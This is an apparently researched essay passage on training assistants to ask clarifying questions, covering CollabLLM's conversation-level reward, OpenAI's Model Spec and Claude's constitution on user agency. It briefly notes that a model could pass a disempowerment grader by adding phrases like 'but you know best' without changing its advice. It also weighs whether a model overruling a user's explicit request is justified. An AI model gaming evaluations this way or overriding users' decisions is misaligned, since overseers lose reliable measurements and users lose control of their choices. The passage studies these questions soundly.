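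These ratings came from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. People who like being agreed with may give high ratings without caring who decides. Users also don't always rate an assistant lower for asking questions. For example, people liked Google's Wayfinding AI, which gives answers while it asks questions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a standard Anthropic preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of picks that took over changed little as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured such replies. The preference model was therefore less biased than raw ratings would suggest,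 but training an assistant to satisfy it would not have corrected the problem.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to solve the washing-machine problem by letting the training process see what happens after the question. Their method has four steps:

1. The assistant writes several possible replies to the user's latest message.
2. For each reply, another language model plays the user, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. This happens three times per reply, because the same reply can lead to different conversations.
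3. A program scores each whole conversation for success at the task, length and interactivity.
4. The reply's reward is the average of these scores, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

In slightly simplified notation, the reward for a reply is

MR(m | h, g) = E_f [ R(t | g) ], where t = h + m + f,

and the score for a whole conversation is

R(t | g) = S(t, g) − min(λ · N(t), 1) + J(t).

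| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MR | The "multiturn-aware reward" for a reply |
| m | The reply |
| h | The conversation so far, including the user's latest message |
| g | The user's goal, which the simulated user knows and the assistant does not |
| f | A simulated continuation of the conversation |
| E_f | The average over possible continuations, which the researchers estimated from three |
| t | The whole conversation: what came before, the reply and the continuation |
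| S(t, g) | Success at the task, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails |
| N(t) | The length of the conversation in tokens, which are words or pieces of words |
| λ | The penalty per token, 0.0005 for programming and mathematics |
| min( , 1) | A cap that keeps the length penalty from exceeding 1 |
| J(t) | A mark from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for interactivity |

In an example from the paper, a simulated user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant wrote one immediately, assuming that the user wanted to convert everything to lower case and remove common words such as "the". The user objected, and the final program still failed. The trained assistant first asked about the user's preferences, and its program passed every test.

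The table below uses invented numbers to show how the method would score two such replies, with three simulated continuations each.

| First reply | Success | Tokens | Length penalty | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant program | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| | 0 | 1,400 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| | 0 | 1,400 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Question | 1 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| | 1 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
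| | 0 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The instant program earns an average of 0.1 and the question earns 0.9, so training would make the question more likely. A rater who saw only the first replies would probably choose the program. In the paper's own example, a language model judging the helpfulness of each reply alone rated the instant program higher, while the forward-looking reward was clearly higher for the question.

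This result is less impressive than it looks because, under its instructions, the judging model can give the top mark for interactivity only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The method therefore rewards asking questions as well as the results of asking them. In the invented example, the question would still score higher without that mark, at 0.2 against −0.3. In a test on document writing, Wu and colleagues found that looking ahead worked better than applying the same kinds of score to the immediate reply alone, so the simulated conversations evidently helped.

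### Better conversations and unnecessary questions

Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with the same model instructed to be proactive and ask questions. In tests with simulated users, the trained versions did 18.5% better on average across writing, programming and mathematics, though the starting scores were low. In mathematics, for example, the instructed model got 12.5% of the problems right, and the best trained version got 16.5%. Its conversations were also shorter, which suggests that well-chosen questions can reduce how much users have to read.

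The researchers then gave a version trained only on programming a different test, with both ambiguous and clear questions about a passage. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90%. On these figures, the trained model would choose correctly between asking and answering more often than the untrained one only if more than about a third of users' questions were ambiguous. It would annoy users with unnecessary clarifying questions in settings where most requests are clear, such as asking for a shop's opening hours.

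The study with human users was more encouraging. Wu and colleagues paid 201 people on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants did not know which assistant they were using.

People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than people whose assistant had only been told to ask questions. About 57% of CollabLLM users rated their finished document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. One participant said that CollabLLM's questions made them "think of things you never thought of", while a user of the original model complained that it just agreed with them. Someone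 who used the model told to ask questions was annoyed that it kept repeating them, and CollabLLM also asked at least one person for information they had already given.

Participants rated their own documents, so we don't know whether independent readers would have preferred them. The result is still good evidence that an assistant can ask questions without taking more of people's time or making them less satisfied, at least on a writing task where they have to supply the material anyway.

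### Simulated patience

A larger worry is that CollabLLM learned from users who always cooperate. For the document task, Wu and colleagues instructed the simulated user to be vague at first, make little effort and occasionally get things wrong, but also to provide the necessary information whenever the assistant asked for details. The simulated user could leave if the assistant seemed unable to help, but they didn't instruct it to get tired of questions.

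The simulated user in training stays and answers the assistant's question, unlike the students who rarely wrote to Khanmigo. In the invented programming example, asking the question leads to a working program in two conversations out of three, while answering instantly does so in one out of three. If more than half of real users left when they saw the question, and so got no program, answering instantly would succeed more often, but training with the simulated user would not reveal this.

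The study with human users does not show whether people would normally leave when an assistant asks them questions, because it required at least eight turns of conversation and paid participants $10 for finishing. A useful next step would be to train assistants with simulated users who sometimes ignore a question or leave, at rates taken from real conversations.

The simulated user's preferences were also unrealistically clear. For the document task, it was given the finished article, so it had a basis for answering any question about length, style or content. Someone who is still forming a view can't answer so easily, and may need a hint or an example before the question makes sense.

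This also limits what CollabLLM can learn about joint inquiry. It is rewarded for questions that draw out information that improves the finished product, but not for whether the user understands the program or could write the next one alone. In principle, developers could add a term for how well the user later does without help. But they would need simulated users who learn roughly as people do, and the student in Teo and colleagues' benchmark shows how far a language model can be from learning that way.

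### OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies can also write down the behaviour they want and train models towards it. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, included a principle called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI said models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid steering them towards an agenda, and clarify assumptions and offer criticism where appropriate. The principle is close to joint inquiry, though it does not require a model to hold back an answer.

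On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". The update added default behaviours to support this value.

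*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage saying that a model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, someone who wants to send an angry email might regret it on reflection. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

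This would have suited the Claude users who regretted sending messages they had not really written. It gives them a reason to pause but lets them decide whether to send the email. The passage requires much less than Socratic tutoring, since the model may supply the missing consideration itself.

Users can also override many of the Model Spec's defaults. If someone asks for a direct answer to a harmless question, the model should normally give one. When a request is unclear, it can either ask or try to cover the likely meanings. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. One such case would be a student who has said they want to learn to write proofs but asks for a finished proof the night before a deadline.

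### Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses a constitution in training and describes it in *Claude's Constitution* as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wanted Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, offer balanced perspectives and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

Under this document, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude should just write the code. This changes if they have said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest.

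Both companies therefore give a lot of weight to what users would want after thinking it over. Their passages differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's is about a choice the user may regret, while Anthropic's is about whether the user should be doing the work themselves. Anthropic's concern is closer to a teacher's, and it would give Claude a reason to offer the student with the deadline a hint. But the student has made an explicit request, and a model that overrules it may be mistaken about what they would want on reflection.

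Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Anthropic argues that models need broad principles to judge well in new situations, but acknowledges that specific rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. The difficulty of testing principles is a drawback here. A tester can easily check whether the fencing tutor gave the answer before six replies had passed, but it is much harder to check whether Claude encouraged independent thinking to the right degree.

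### Checking whether models comply

OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and promises to report departures from it in places such as its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model.

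OpenAI has published a first sample of evaluation prompts alongside the Model Spec, but the sample predates the October 2026 version. *HumanAgencyBench* tests related behaviour, such as guiding a user towards an answer instead of stating it. However, a model could score well on this benchmark and still depart from either company's rules, which also allow direct answers.

Sharma and colleagues' 360 prompts come close to testing the constitution's ideas about users' independence. When a user asked Claude to make a value judgment for them, a direct answer counted as disempowering. Claude could avoid that label by declining, asking for the user's consent or turning the question back to the user's own values. Sharma and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke bad replies, so the results can't show how often Claude disempowers users in ordinary use.

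Their grading also shows how easily a model could pass such a test without changing much. The language model that graded the replies sometimes graded identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best". A user could still follow the advice without thinking any more than before. Researchers would have to test users as well as replies to find out whether the rules preserve people's judgment.
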